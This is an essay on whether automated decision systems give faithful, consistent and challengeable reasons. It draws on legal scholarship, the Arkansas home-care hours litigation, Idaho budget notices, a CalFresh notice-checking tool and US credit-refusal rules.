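# Automated decisions that give reasons: intelligible, consistent and open to institutional challenge

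## Explanations, justifications and consistent reasons

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people or prepare decisions for an official or employee to approve. Banks use them to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies to set benefits, immigration departments to sort applications, and platform companies to suspend workers' accounts. The person affected usually sees the outcome and the stated reason, which is the ground the institution gives them for the decision, often in a sentence or two.

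Institutions built procedures around giving reasons long before they had computers. When a court states why a claimant lost, she can appeal against those reasons, a higher court can correct them, and later claimants can cite them. A computer can produce a decision without such reasons, or with reasons added afterwards, which leaves these procedures little to work on. Some of the disagreement about how to fix this arises because everyday speech treats "explanation" and "justification" as near-synonyms. An explanation describes what caused a system's output, while a justification shows that a decision is right under the rules and norms that govern it.

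### From explaining advice to justifying decisions

Computer scientists started with explanation. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an interactive program that helped physicians choose treatments for hospital patients with bacterial infections. The team thought doctors would be unlikely to follow a computer's advice without understanding the reasons for it, so they designed the program to answer questions about its recommendations. Physicians could then reject the advice if they found that "a crucial step in the decision process cannot be justified", as the team wrote in 1975. In *Explanation and justification* (2021), Gillian Hadfield, then a law professor at the University of Toronto, starts from MYCIN to ask what institutions owe the people they decide about.

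MYCIN was a rule-based program, meaning that people wrote the steps it used to make decisions. Looking up which steps had applied was enough to explain an output. Because the steps were medical guidance from experts, a doctor could read them and judge whether they were good medicine, so the explanation came very close to being a justification.

A trained model is software that has learned its decision pattern from data, and what explains its decision may not justify it. A programmer sets a goal and supplies thousands or millions of past cases, and the software finds whatever combinations of inputs best predict the result. The pattern may be very accurate, but nobody wrote it as a rule, and it may match nothing that a doctor or a lender would recognise as a ground for deciding. Researchers probe such models with tools such as feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed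 to the output, and counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A language model is a trained model that produces text, including written reasons. It can write like a careful official about almost any outcome, so the text alone is poor evidence of how the outcome came about. Institutions also combine these kinds of software, for instance by feeding a trained model's score into a hand-written rule with a cut-off.

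Hadfield objects that the probing tools serve the wrong audience. They help an engineer make a system safer or a doctor decide when to trust it, but a patient or borrower wants to know whether the decision was fair, whether it rested on legitimate considerations, and whether the decision-maker followed the rules for making it. Market rules, for example, allow a bank to refuse to lend when the risk of default and the cost of administering the loan outweigh the interest it would earn. The bank may even judge this from the category of borrowers the applicant belongs to. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is therefore a valid justification. Refusing her because of her race, gender or neighbourhood is not valid, since anti-discrimination law rules out those reasons. Nor is refusing her because she did not bribe the loan officer, or because the officer staked her application in a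 poker game and lost.

If a loan officer's brain were scanned while he decided to refuse a loan, the scan might accurately show that a certain region was instrumental in the refusal. Hadfield argues that this is a cause of the refusal, not a good or bad reason for it, and that no lending rule covers it. She thinks most of what explainable AI (the research field that grew out of work like MYCIN's) offers the public is of this kind. It gives the people affected too much technical detail that they can do little with, and too little connection to the rules by which anyone would judge the decision, so she thinks they need "justifiable AI" instead.

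The argument seems right about what people want to know, but explanation matters more than the scanner example suggests. Hadfield herself says that people want causal detail where causation bears on a rule, and it very often does. A rule against refusing loans because of race, for example, is about causes. A bank can easily give a permitted type of reason, such as "not profitable", and the only way to find out whether race determined the decision is to look at what caused the output. So an institution needs explanations as evidence for its justifications, even if it never shows the borrower those explanations.

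Hadfield wants automated systems brought inside institutional procedures like those that already govern medicine. Review by colleagues, complaints to licensing bodies and malpractice suits all oblige a doctor to give reasons and expose those reasons to scrutiny. She and her colleagues were exploring a licence that would let an organisation deploy a system only if its human managers could adequately justify the system's decisions. Legislators had been less definite. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people certain rights over fully automated decisions, and Canada's Bill C-11, which lapsed when Parliament dissolved in August 2021, would have granted an explanation on request, but neither text defines "explanation".

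### Four tests for a stated reason

The loan case shows four tests that a stated reason can fail. The rules must permit the reason. It must be faithful, meaning that it is the actual basis for the decision and not a pretext. The person affected must be able to understand and challenge it. The institution must also apply it to like cases. A bank fails this last test if it holds one borrower to a reason and waives it for others.

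The permitted reasons for a refusal depend on the institution. A lender may refuse an applicant because the loan would be unprofitable, but a benefits office may not refuse a claim on that basis, since its statute normally lists the grounds for refusal.

A stated reason is faithful if it actually determined the decision. A reason can be unfaithful without anyone lying. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a model that predicts whether a convict will reoffend, trained on records in which age, ethnicity and criminal history are correlated. A second program, added to explain the first, might report that the model rated a person as high risk because of his age when it was using his ethnicity. Because of the correlation, the false reason would still predict the model's outputs fairly well, and someone checking a few dozen cases could easily accept it.

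For people to understand and challenge an automated decision, the explanation must be plainly worded and they must have somewhere to take an objection. This is usually effective human review, in which a person with the information, time and authority to change the outcome reconsiders the decision. An employee who can only repeat the score does not provide it. If a borrower learns that the bank counted a debt she has already paid, she can do very little about it without such a reviewer.

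The last test is whether the institution applies the reason to like cases. Discussions of explainable AI leave out this test more often than the others, although it follows from giving a reason at all.

### Why a reason reaches beyond its case

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, argued in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons" that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. The decision "Refuse Ms Okafor" concerns one person, but the reason "because she has lived here for less than twelve months" applies to everyone else who arrived within the year. An official who gives that reason therefore takes on a commitment to refuse them too, including people she has not yet met. Schauer treated this commitment as a presumption that other considerations can outweigh, but an official who departs from it owes some explanation. Decision-makers who give no reasons, such as a jury that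 returns only a verdict, make no such commitment about later cases.

Consistency of reasons means that a reason used to decide one case must also decide every like case, unless the institution states a relevant difference. Stating such a difference, which lawyers call distinguishing, allows a later case to be decided differently.

Institutions need to be able to distinguish new cases from earlier ones, because the general reasons they give always cover cases they did not foresee. Schauer's textbook *Thinking Like a Lawyer* discusses an example from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller. A rule bans vehicles from a park, and some citizens want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but excluding it for that reason looks absurd. A sensible official would say that the truck stands still and endangers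 nobody, which is itself a reason that also covers the next stationary memorial.

What makes two cases alike is a hard question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists among the main philosophical problems of precedent. A stated reason partly answers it by identifying the feature that brought the case under the rule. It leaves open which differences are relevant, and an ingenious official can always find some difference. Courts that follow precedent guard against this in various ways, some of which computer scientists have modelled formally. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer even argues that a strong system of precedent presumptively requires judges to ignore relevant differences to preserve stability and predictability. Consistency of reasons, as defined here, is less demanding because it lets an official depart from earlier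 decisions if she explains why.

Hadfield developed a further argument for why this matters with the political scientist Barry Weingast. Their *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014) asks how legal order could hold up without a central authority strong enough to punish every breach. In their answer, ordinary people penalise wrongdoers by withdrawing cooperation or spoiling their reputation. These penalties leave the person who imposes them worse off and do little unless others join in, so each person needs to know what the others will treat as wrongful. Some institution therefore has to supply a common classification, and people can coordinate on it only if they can predict how it will apply to new conduct, whoever is involved. In the model, the order is stable only if the institution has what Hadfield and Weingast call legal attributes. Their earlier article, *What is Law?*, names generality,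 impersonality, open process and stability. Impersonal reasoning, the attribute closest to the present subject, requires the outcome to depend on features of the case that anyone could check, and not on who the parties are or which official handles the case.

This is a theoretical model of how a community enforces its rules, so extending it to single automated decisions, such as a benefits office refusing a claim, is an inference. Still, the mechanism carries over in part. A tenant deciding whether to move house before applying, or an advice worker deciding whether an appeal is worth the trouble, has to predict what the office will do from the reasons it has given other people. Those reasons are useless for prediction if they do not govern later cases.

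### A measure of inconsistency

Consistency of reasons has one practical advantage over the other tests, which is that an institution can count it from its own files. Take a reason R for refusing people. Collect every case in which R held and the file records no exception, and find the share that the institution decided against R, that is, by granting the request:

inconsistency rate of R = (cases decided against R) ÷ (all cases where R held and no exception was recorded)

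Suppose an office refuses requests from 200 people in a year because they have lived in the area for under twelve months. In the same year it grants the requests of 30 other people who had also lived there for under twelve months, and their files contain no explanation. The reason applied in 230 cases and the office went against it in 30, a rate of 30/230, or 13%.

The denominator includes every case in which R held, whatever ground the office gave for its decision. If the office had also refused 50 newcomers for another reason, such as missing documents, those cases would count too, because R held and the outcome agreed with it. The rate would then fall to 30/280, about 11%. An auditor who collects only the refusal letters that mention residence will miss these 50 cases. She will also miss the 30 grants, which the measure is meant to count, because people who get what they asked for seldom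 receive a letter of reasons. The measure therefore works only if the office records length of residence for every applicant.

A manager could cheat by going back and marking the 30 files as exceptions for "special circumstances", which would cut the rate to zero without changing how anyone was treated. An exception should therefore count only when the office states a relevant difference, such as that the applicant had moved to care for a sick parent. That difference is a new reason, so an auditor can run the same calculation on it by checking how many other newcomers who had moved to care for a parent the office refused.

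Vague reasons defeat the measure altogether. Nobody can say for how many of the successful applicants "insufficient ties to the area" was also true.

A rule can have an exception rate of zero and still be bad. A lender that rejects every applicant from one neighbourhood is consistent, but it is breaking the law. A low rate also doesn't prove that the stated reason is faithful. In Peters's reoffending example, age and ethnicity might be so closely correlated that "rated high risk because of age" would have few exceptions even if age played no part in the decisions. A high rate is more informative, because it shows that the stated reason did not fully determine the decisions. But the rate doesn't show how the exceptions are distributed. Thirty unexplained grants scattered across a year suggest clerical error, while thirty to applicants of one nationality suggest bias.

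### The double-standard dispute

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because those critics overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, divides their argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

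The evidence for the claim about humans comes from psychology. In a "choice blindness" experiment that Peters describes, participants picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to justify choosing it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. On this view, people invent reasons so readily that a recruiter's account of why she rejected an applicant is worth no more than the output of a program that guesses at a model's reasons.

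Peters replies that people tend to bring their later conduct into line with the reasons they have given, because they expect to be criticised for inconsistency. A recruiter who says that she rejected a candidate for lack of experience leads her colleagues to expect that she will judge others the same way. If she then hires someone equally inexperienced, they will criticise her. Follow-up studies of choice blindness support Peters to some extent. Participants who had defended the swapped photograph went on choosing that face when the experimenters asked again. In another study the experimenters reversed people's ratings of a policy statement, and the altered opinion persisted a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it. A program that explains a black-box model has no such effect on the model. It can keep reporting "age" while the model goes on using ethnicity, until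 a programmer notices.

This is the psychological side of Schauer's commitment. The recruiter's reason may be invented in the first case but true in all the later ones. Under the four tests, the first applicant then received an unfaithful reason, while the later applicants gained consistency. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, and he sets aside arrangements in which people check and correct an interpretable model.

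Peters is less convincing when he infers that people must usually live up to their reasons because accusations of inconsistency are rare. That may hold among colleagues who watch each other work. But a person refused by a large office sees only the decision in her own case and cannot accuse anybody of treating the next applicant differently, so accusations would be rare even if the office were inconsistent. Peters notes that, to his knowledge, nobody had tested whether human or automated explanations better predict later decisions. An auditor could do so by computing the inconsistency rate for twenty caseworkers and for a model on the same reasons. In later work, Zerilli proposes roughly this kind of standard, under which explanations of a model should predict its decisions at least as accurately as officials' explanations predict theirs.

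Others dispute the premise that equally opaque human and algorithmic decisions would deserve equal treatment. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that people should sometimes demand more transparency of algorithms than of human beings. The demand also comes partly from a mistake. Young (2022), reporting for the British Psychological Society on experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, writes that the researchers attribute it to people's false belief that they understand how other people decide.

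Comparing one mind with one machine may be the wrong comparison for institutions. Peters mentions an objection by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, that in courts and similar bodies, norms and outside checks make up for the failings of individual decision-makers. A judge's private motives may be as obscure as any neural network, but she has to publish reasons, and another court can reverse her. If an agency publishes reasons for a model's decisions, lets another body reverse them, and changes the model whenever its outputs depart from those reasons, it does for the model what Peters says the recruiter does for herself. Peters expects resistance to this, because making a complex model follow simple reasons may reduce the accuracy that was the point of using it.

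### Who must justify what, and to whom

Hadfield writes mostly about justifying decisions to the individuals they affect. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, consider this focus too narrow. They define one party as accountable to another when it must justify its conduct and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. A borrower acting alone cannot impose a sanction and will probably not understand the model. So they want institutions to justify the whole system, including its aims and the choices made in building it, mainly to regulators with the information and power to act.

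They give the example of a driver who wakes up paralysed after a car crash and asks why she crashed. The crash investigator's report, left by her bed, describes the forces on the wheel stud and the broken polymers on the left side of the car. All of it may be true, but she wanted Ford to justify how the wheel came off a month after it serviced the car. They then imagine that Facebook lets users change their recorded gender, location or habits and watch their News Feed change. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats. He would still not know why the company ranks posts by engagement, and the tool might leave him feeling that the company had answered him.

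In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, makes a similar argument against governments. Her example is "Catch and Revoke", a programme the US State Department announced in March 2025, in which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It at first cited a 1952 immigration statute and later mentioned only a criminal-records check, and it showed the students no evidence. Pamuk doubts that counterfactual explanations would help people in such a position. She imagines a child-protection agency telling parents what they must change to get their child back. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and could not question whether the advice made sense. She wants the system as a whole to be justified in terms the public can understand and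 by standards the public has settled politically.

Moving everything up to that level has a drawback. A regulator may rightly approve a system that still holds the wrong income figure for one claimant, and she needs to know that the figure decided her case. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, gives the best account of why individuals need reasons of their own. She bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to speak up for oneself inside an institution. This includes having a say in the rules, adjusting one's conduct to them, and getting mistakes corrected. The interest is important where the institution is hierarchical and people cannot realistically avoid it, as with the courts, the welfare office and, for most people, the job market.

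Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied unsuccessfully for low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw the possible discrimination and filed a complaint. She asks what would have happened if his father had not been a lawyer. Behm would have had the same evidence but no idea what to do with it, because a layman cannot tell from a score what it stands for or why an employer thinks it matters. People need the rule together with the reasons in its favour, which she calls a rule-based normative explanation. This is close to what Hadfield means by a justification.

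Vredenburgh also considers the objection that such a right would be too burdensome. Simple explanations may be too crude to be useful, detailed ones may be beyond most people, and tailoring an explanation to each person would burden the institution heavily. She answers that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules, with free experts to help them use it. Such a description is often sufficient. For example, the Australian government sent out mistaken debt notices because its program assumed that welfare claimants earned their yearly income evenly across the year, which seasonal workers do not. Anyone who knew the general method could see the flaw without inspecting individual files.

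She would still let an institution make decisions with a complex model and explain them with a simpler set of rules that approximates it, but these explanations can fail the test of faithfulness. If the simple rules reproduce the model's decision for 95 applicants in every 100, the other five receive a clear and lawful reason that would have produced the opposite decision if applied to their own files.

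## Home-care hours in Arkansas

On 1 January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a rule-based program, instead of nurses, to decide how much help disabled people received at home. The help comes through ARChoices, part of Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes that the federal government and the states fund jointly. ARChoices pays carers to help people wash, dress, eat and take their medicine, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. For about seventeen years before that, a department nurse had assessed each person and used her professional judgment to set their weekly hours, as the Arkansas Supreme Court recounted in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The people who later sued had received up to 56 hours a week.

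### From a nurse's answers to a number of hours

Under the new system, a nurse still visited and filled in a questionnaire called ArPath, which had 286 questions. Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented recipients in court, describes it in *ARChoices*, a 2017 handout for people facing cuts. The nurse recorded diagnoses such as cerebral palsy and diabetes, treatments such as dialysis, and problems such as pressure sores. She also scored how much help the person needed with everyday tasks, generally from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). Some tasks were defined narrowly. For example, "eating" meant getting food and drink into the mouth and did not include cooking.

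The program then applied 16 pages of rules, known as Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, which sorted each person into one of 23 tiers. The department had assigned each tier a fixed number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. A nurse who thought the hours were too low could not move the person to another tier. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had based those hours on. So even someone who could follow how the rules led to a tier had no way to check why that tier was given 32 hours rather than 40.

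The tool was meant partly to make allocations uniform. The Arkansas Department of Human Services states in *Court Ordered Information* that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with "an objective tool". The federal agency held to this during the litigation that followed, when one of its officials wrote that it would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

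Recipients heard almost nothing about the change. In December 2015 Craig Cloud, who ran the division in charge, told them by letter that the scheme was getting a new name and that they would "continue to receive the same services". The plaintiffs later used the department's own data to show that, by 1 May 2016, the switch had cut hours for 47% of recipients and raised them for 43%. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 hours a week to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she could not prepare her own meals, and that she had been left in soiled clothing.

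### The federal case: whether the notices gave reasons

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a state to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property, and courts count an existing Medicaid benefit as property. The US District Court for the District of Idaho set out the law in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a dispute about a similar program. Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court weighs three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong decision and how much extra safeguards would help, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

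The federal appeals court that heard the Idaho dispute in 2015 held that due process requires a notice to tell people why their benefit fell, in enough detail to "prepare a responsive defense". If it gives only the new figure, they cannot tell whether to dispute a fact, the rule or the arithmetic. Due process also requires ascertainable standards, meaning written criteria clear enough to stop officials from deciding arbitrarily.

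Ethel Jacobs and Bradley Ledgerwood brought a federal suit on these grounds in May 2016. Jacobs was 90, and an assessment that February had set her care at 35 hours a week, down from 46. Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was due to drop from 56 hours to 32, but he won an appeal inside the department in June, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The court then dismissed him from the case for lack of standing. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), it protected Jacobs's hours until the trial but declined to block the questionnaire or the scheme as a whole.

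After a three-day trial in October 2016, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) for Jacobs on notice and for the department on ascertainable standards. Judge D. P. Marshall gave his reasons orally, and the two-page judgment does not repeat them. *2nd suit filed over in home care cuts*, in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reports that he found too little information in Jacobs's notice about why her hours were being cut. The two rulings are compatible because the criteria existed in a 16-page written form, but nobody had explained to Jacobs, in a way she could use, how they applied to her case.

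The department revised its notices, and in January 2019 it replaced RUGs with a different assessment tool, but complaints about reasons continued. Jacqueline Dearmore alleges that a November 2019 notice cut her care from 143 hours a month to 103 without stating that this was a reduction or explaining why. In *Elder v. Putnam* (2021), the same federal court refused to dismiss the suit that she and two others had brought, though at that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

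### Idaho's itemised notices

Idaho gave people more detail than Arkansas did. Its software set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities by starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made other adjustments. The department attached a copy of the calculation to its notice. This copy was as good as a feature attribution can be, because the listed amounts were the calculation itself. The courts still found the notice inadequate because it did not specify why the budget had fallen since the previous year.

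The department's third draft failed on a smaller point, because it let the assessor tick one box to show that she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. If she had relied on someone else's remark, a man might learn that he had supposedly got better at dressing himself but not who had said so. Judge B. Lynn Winmill suggested separate boxes for observing and verifying, with a required explanation beside the second.

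He also went further than the Arkansas court by holding that the budget tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The department had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733 to build the tool. The department itself estimated that the tool would set inadequate budgets for up to 15% of participants. When staff still reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of those they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the error rate across all budgets, because people with low budgets had more reason to request a review. It still suggests that staff were catching many mistakes before the department abolished these reviews.

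The remaining appeals were a poor substitute. Hearing officers could send a decision back but could not change a budget. They also refused to let people use the scored assessment booklet at hearings, because a publisher held the copyright. The judge noted that a few points in the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and he ordered the department to find a way for people to use it.

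### The state case: whether the department had adopted the rule properly

Ledgerwood and six others sued again in January 2017, this time in an Arkansas court and on a different question. The state's Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to give thirty days' notice of a proposed rule, including a statement of the rule's substance or a description of the issues. A rule adopted without substantial compliance is invalid.

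In August 2015 the department published a 242-page packet that contained the RUGs rule. The official notice at the front covered merging two older schemes and raising a rate of pay from $4.19 to $4.50 per quarter-hour. Cloud admitted in court that the notice did not mention RUGs. In November 2017 the state Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs because they would probably win. They won in May 2018, when the trial court barred the department from using RUGs for anyone in the state until it adopted the rule properly.

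The department responded to the trial court's order with an emergency rule, and the court held it in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the rule had not violated the order's express terms, as Justia summarises in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The wider dispute later ended. While its appeal was pending, the department adopted a new rule and the trial court lifted its ban, as the Arkansas Supreme Court noted in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

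The outcome of this case did not depend on whether anyone's hours were right or whether any individual had received a reason. The department could have satisfied the Act with the same tiers and the same cuts if it had announced RUGs clearly in 2015. But recipients and their advocates could then have asked, before the cuts began, where the hours for each tier came from.

### Equal treatment without a usable reason

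The program treated identical answers identically, so a reason such as "you are in this tier, and this tier gets 32 hours" applied to everyone in the tier. Since no nurse could override the program, its inconsistency rate should have been zero, which few human institutions could match.

A zero rate can hide a mistake in the software, though. Legal Aid of Arkansas reports in a handout that, at the federal trial, the department's software, supplied by an outside vendor, and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. Both were meant to apply the same rules, so at least one was wrong. The handout gives the plaintiffs' side, and it does not trace the cause or estimate how many people the discrepancy affected. If the fault was in the code, it would have affected everyone with the same answers in the same way, and an auditor comparing recipients with one another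 would not have found it. The discrepancy came to light only because someone who knew the rules worked through a case independently. The department could not easily have done this itself. According to the handout, Cloud and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

This ignorance was technically avoidable. RUGs was a set of written rules, and anyone with the software could have found out which answers mattered by changing them one at a time and rerunning it. If a woman learned that her hours would rise from 35 to 46 when her score for getting on and off the toilet changed from "limited" to "extensive" help, she would know which answer to contest and what evidence to bring.

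Even that would have answered only half of her question. In 2016 the program was setting many people's hours for the first time, and their health may not have changed since a nurse last set them. For them, the accurate reason was that the department had changed its method and the new one gave fewer hours to people with their answers. Any reason that cited only their condition would have misled them, and the December letter had told them that only the name was changing.

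The program plausibly treated people more equally than nurses' discretion had, since two similar people could get different hours if different nurses visited them. The federal agency evidently thought this plausible too, but the department's published account gives no figures on how much nurses varied. The program raised or lowered hours for about nine in ten recipients, which shows that its allocations differed from the nurses' but not which were right.

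The department may well have been able to check how consistently its nurses assigned hours. From 2013 to 2015 they filled in the long questionnaire and then set the hours themselves. If the department kept those files, it could have sorted the people in them into the RUGs tiers and measured how much the hours varied within each tier. Wide variation among people with nearly the same answers would have been good evidence for the program. The tool also left nurses some discretion, because they still had to decide whether someone needed "limited" or "extensive" help.

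The department could also have combined the two methods, with the software proposing a number of hours and a nurse able to depart from it by recording a relevant difference, which later nurses would then have to apply to similar people. It is unclear whether the federal agency would have accepted this. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, dissenting from the 2019 contempt ruling, said the department had not indicated that it had even asked about other methods, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*.

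*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes thin from thick legality. Thin legality consists of publication, stability and consistent application. Thick legality adds public authorship, reasons that the audience can follow, and a way to contest decisions. The Arkansas program applied its rule consistently, but the state court faulted how the department had announced the rule, and the federal court faulted the reasons the department gave.

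### Checking written reasons against the statute

Jacobs needed a federal trial to establish that her notice was inadequate. Software might find some defective notices more cheaply. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, proposes a program that tests an agency's written explanation against the law. "Neuro-symbolic" means that the program combines a trained model, which handles ordinary language, with software that applies fixed logical rules. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla built it for CalFresh, California's version of the main US food-assistance programme. County offices must give the legal basis in a written notice when they refuse, reduce or end CalFresh benefits.

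The first step is to build a vocabulary. Software goes through California's CalFresh regulations, extracts terms such as "household" and "gross income", and merges near-duplicates. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then translates each provision into a logical rule that uses only this vocabulary, and the system stores the rule with its citation. The provision on income becomes:

gross income > limit for household size → not eligible

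The same model next translates the agency's explanation into the same notation, and the system adds the facts of the case. The model only translates here, whereas in Nevada's benefit appeals a language model drafts the decision itself. A satisfiability solver then checks whether the resulting logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. If they can, the explanation passes. Otherwise, the solver returns a small set of conflicting statements, and the stored citations show which provisions are involved.

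One test case concerned a man in San Diego who lived alone and worked part-time at Target. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The county ended his CalFresh benefits because his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one, which the researchers entered as $2,082. The solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver reported a contradiction and identified the income provision, section 63-409.111.

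They repeated this with 50 published decisions from California's benefit hearings, ten for each of five grounds of eligibility. The original case files were unavailable, so they reconstructed the notice, the outcome and the facts from each decision. They ran each case once as it stood and once with the outcome reversed, for 100 tests.

| Ground | Correct verdicts | Score for finding the right provision (F1) |
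|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the system misses the right provision or names wrong ones as well. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the expected provision consistently appeared among those named. If so, a score of 0.51 for income means roughly one in three of the provisions the system named was correct. A lawyer could work with that, but a claimant without a lawyer would struggle.

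The verdicts look better than they are because the faulty explanations were so easy to spot. They were made by reversing the outcomes of genuine cases, so a notice might approve someone because she earns too much, which no county would do. The paper's abstract claims that the method reveals violations even when an explanation seems reasonable to a human reader, but these cases do not test that claim. The researchers acknowledge that they used controlled cases, each resting on a single provision.

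A pass also means only that the explanation and the law do not contradict each other. Suppose a county refuses a woman with $800 in savings because "savings above $500 disqualify you", when the legal limit is $3,000. The solver would find nothing wrong, because the legal rule disqualifies people above $3,000 but does not settle whether anyone else is eligible. To catch the error, the system would also need a rule that anyone who meets every condition is eligible. The paper describes its rules as implications, necessary conditions and disqualifying grounds, which would not supply one.

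Errors can also arise in translating the regulations into rules. The regulations require a student to meet at least one exemption to be eligible. A sample rule in the paper renders this as "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption". Under that rule, a student without an exemption is a contradiction, so a lawful refusal would fail the check. Student status was the only ground with wrong verdicts, though the paper does not identify their cause.

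In the San Diego case, the system also failed to check the point in dispute. At his hearing, the man did not dispute the amounts but said someone had told him his unemployment benefit would not count as income. The system took the total as given and checked only the comparison with the limit, which nobody had contested. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules cannot fully capture discretionary or open-ended standards, such as the "health and safety" test that often decided appeals in Idaho. The check would not have helped Jacobs much either, because an explanation can omit important facts without contradicting anything.

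Even with all of this fixed, the checker would accept a lawful reason that had not decided the case. Suppose a county's computer stops a man's benefits because it failed to register a form he had sent in, but the notice gives his income as the reason. His income is above the limit and the law permits that reason, so the checker accepts the notice. He then cuts his working hours and his income drops below the limit, but his benefits stay stopped because of the form, which nobody has mentioned to him. The checker can't detect this because it has only the notice, the facts and the regulations. The county could detect it by running its eligibility program again with a lower income and seeing whether the program still refused him.

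## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must tell them the actual reasons. It may not give a different lawful ground, as the county could when it stopped a man's food assistance over a missing form but cited his income. This duty also applies when a lender closes a customer's account, worsens its terms or declines to raise its credit limit. It comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal statute, and Regulation B, which implements the act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, maintains the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it.

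### How the duty arose

Congress passed ECOA in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Act now bars lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, and from penalising applicants because their income comes from public assistance. The CFPB recounts the thinking behind the amendment in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The Senate report on the amendment called the notice "a strong and necessary adjunct to the antidiscrimination purpose of the legislation". In 1983 a federal appeals court explained that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less inclined to discriminate.

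The Senate also wanted to educate borrowers. An applicant who learns why a lender refused her can try to improve her record, or point out that the lender relied on wrong or incomplete information. It expected some benefit to competition too, presumably because a borrower who knows why one lender refused her can judge whether to try another.

The reasons given for refusing credit must meet different requirements for deterrence and for education. Deterrence works mainly through regulators and litigants, who can compare files, which a refused applicant cannot do. They need the reason to be faithful to how the decision was made. To educate the borrower, the reason must also point to something that would change the result, which a faithful reason does not always do.

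### What the notice has to contain

Once an application is complete, the lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. It can send the reasons with the refusal or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. Regulation B requires the lender to state the principal reasons and to be specific. The lender may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

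Most of the detail in the CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, concerns whether the stated reasons are the real ones. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender must say "age of automobile", even if she does not see how that relates to repaying a loan. A lender that had enough information to decide cannot give an incomplete application as its reason. If a scoring program screens applicants and an employee reviews those who pass, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

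The commentary sets a much lower standard for whether the applicant can understand the reason. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. She can probably guess that her residence was too short, but if the reason is the age of her car, she may not know whether it was too old or too new.

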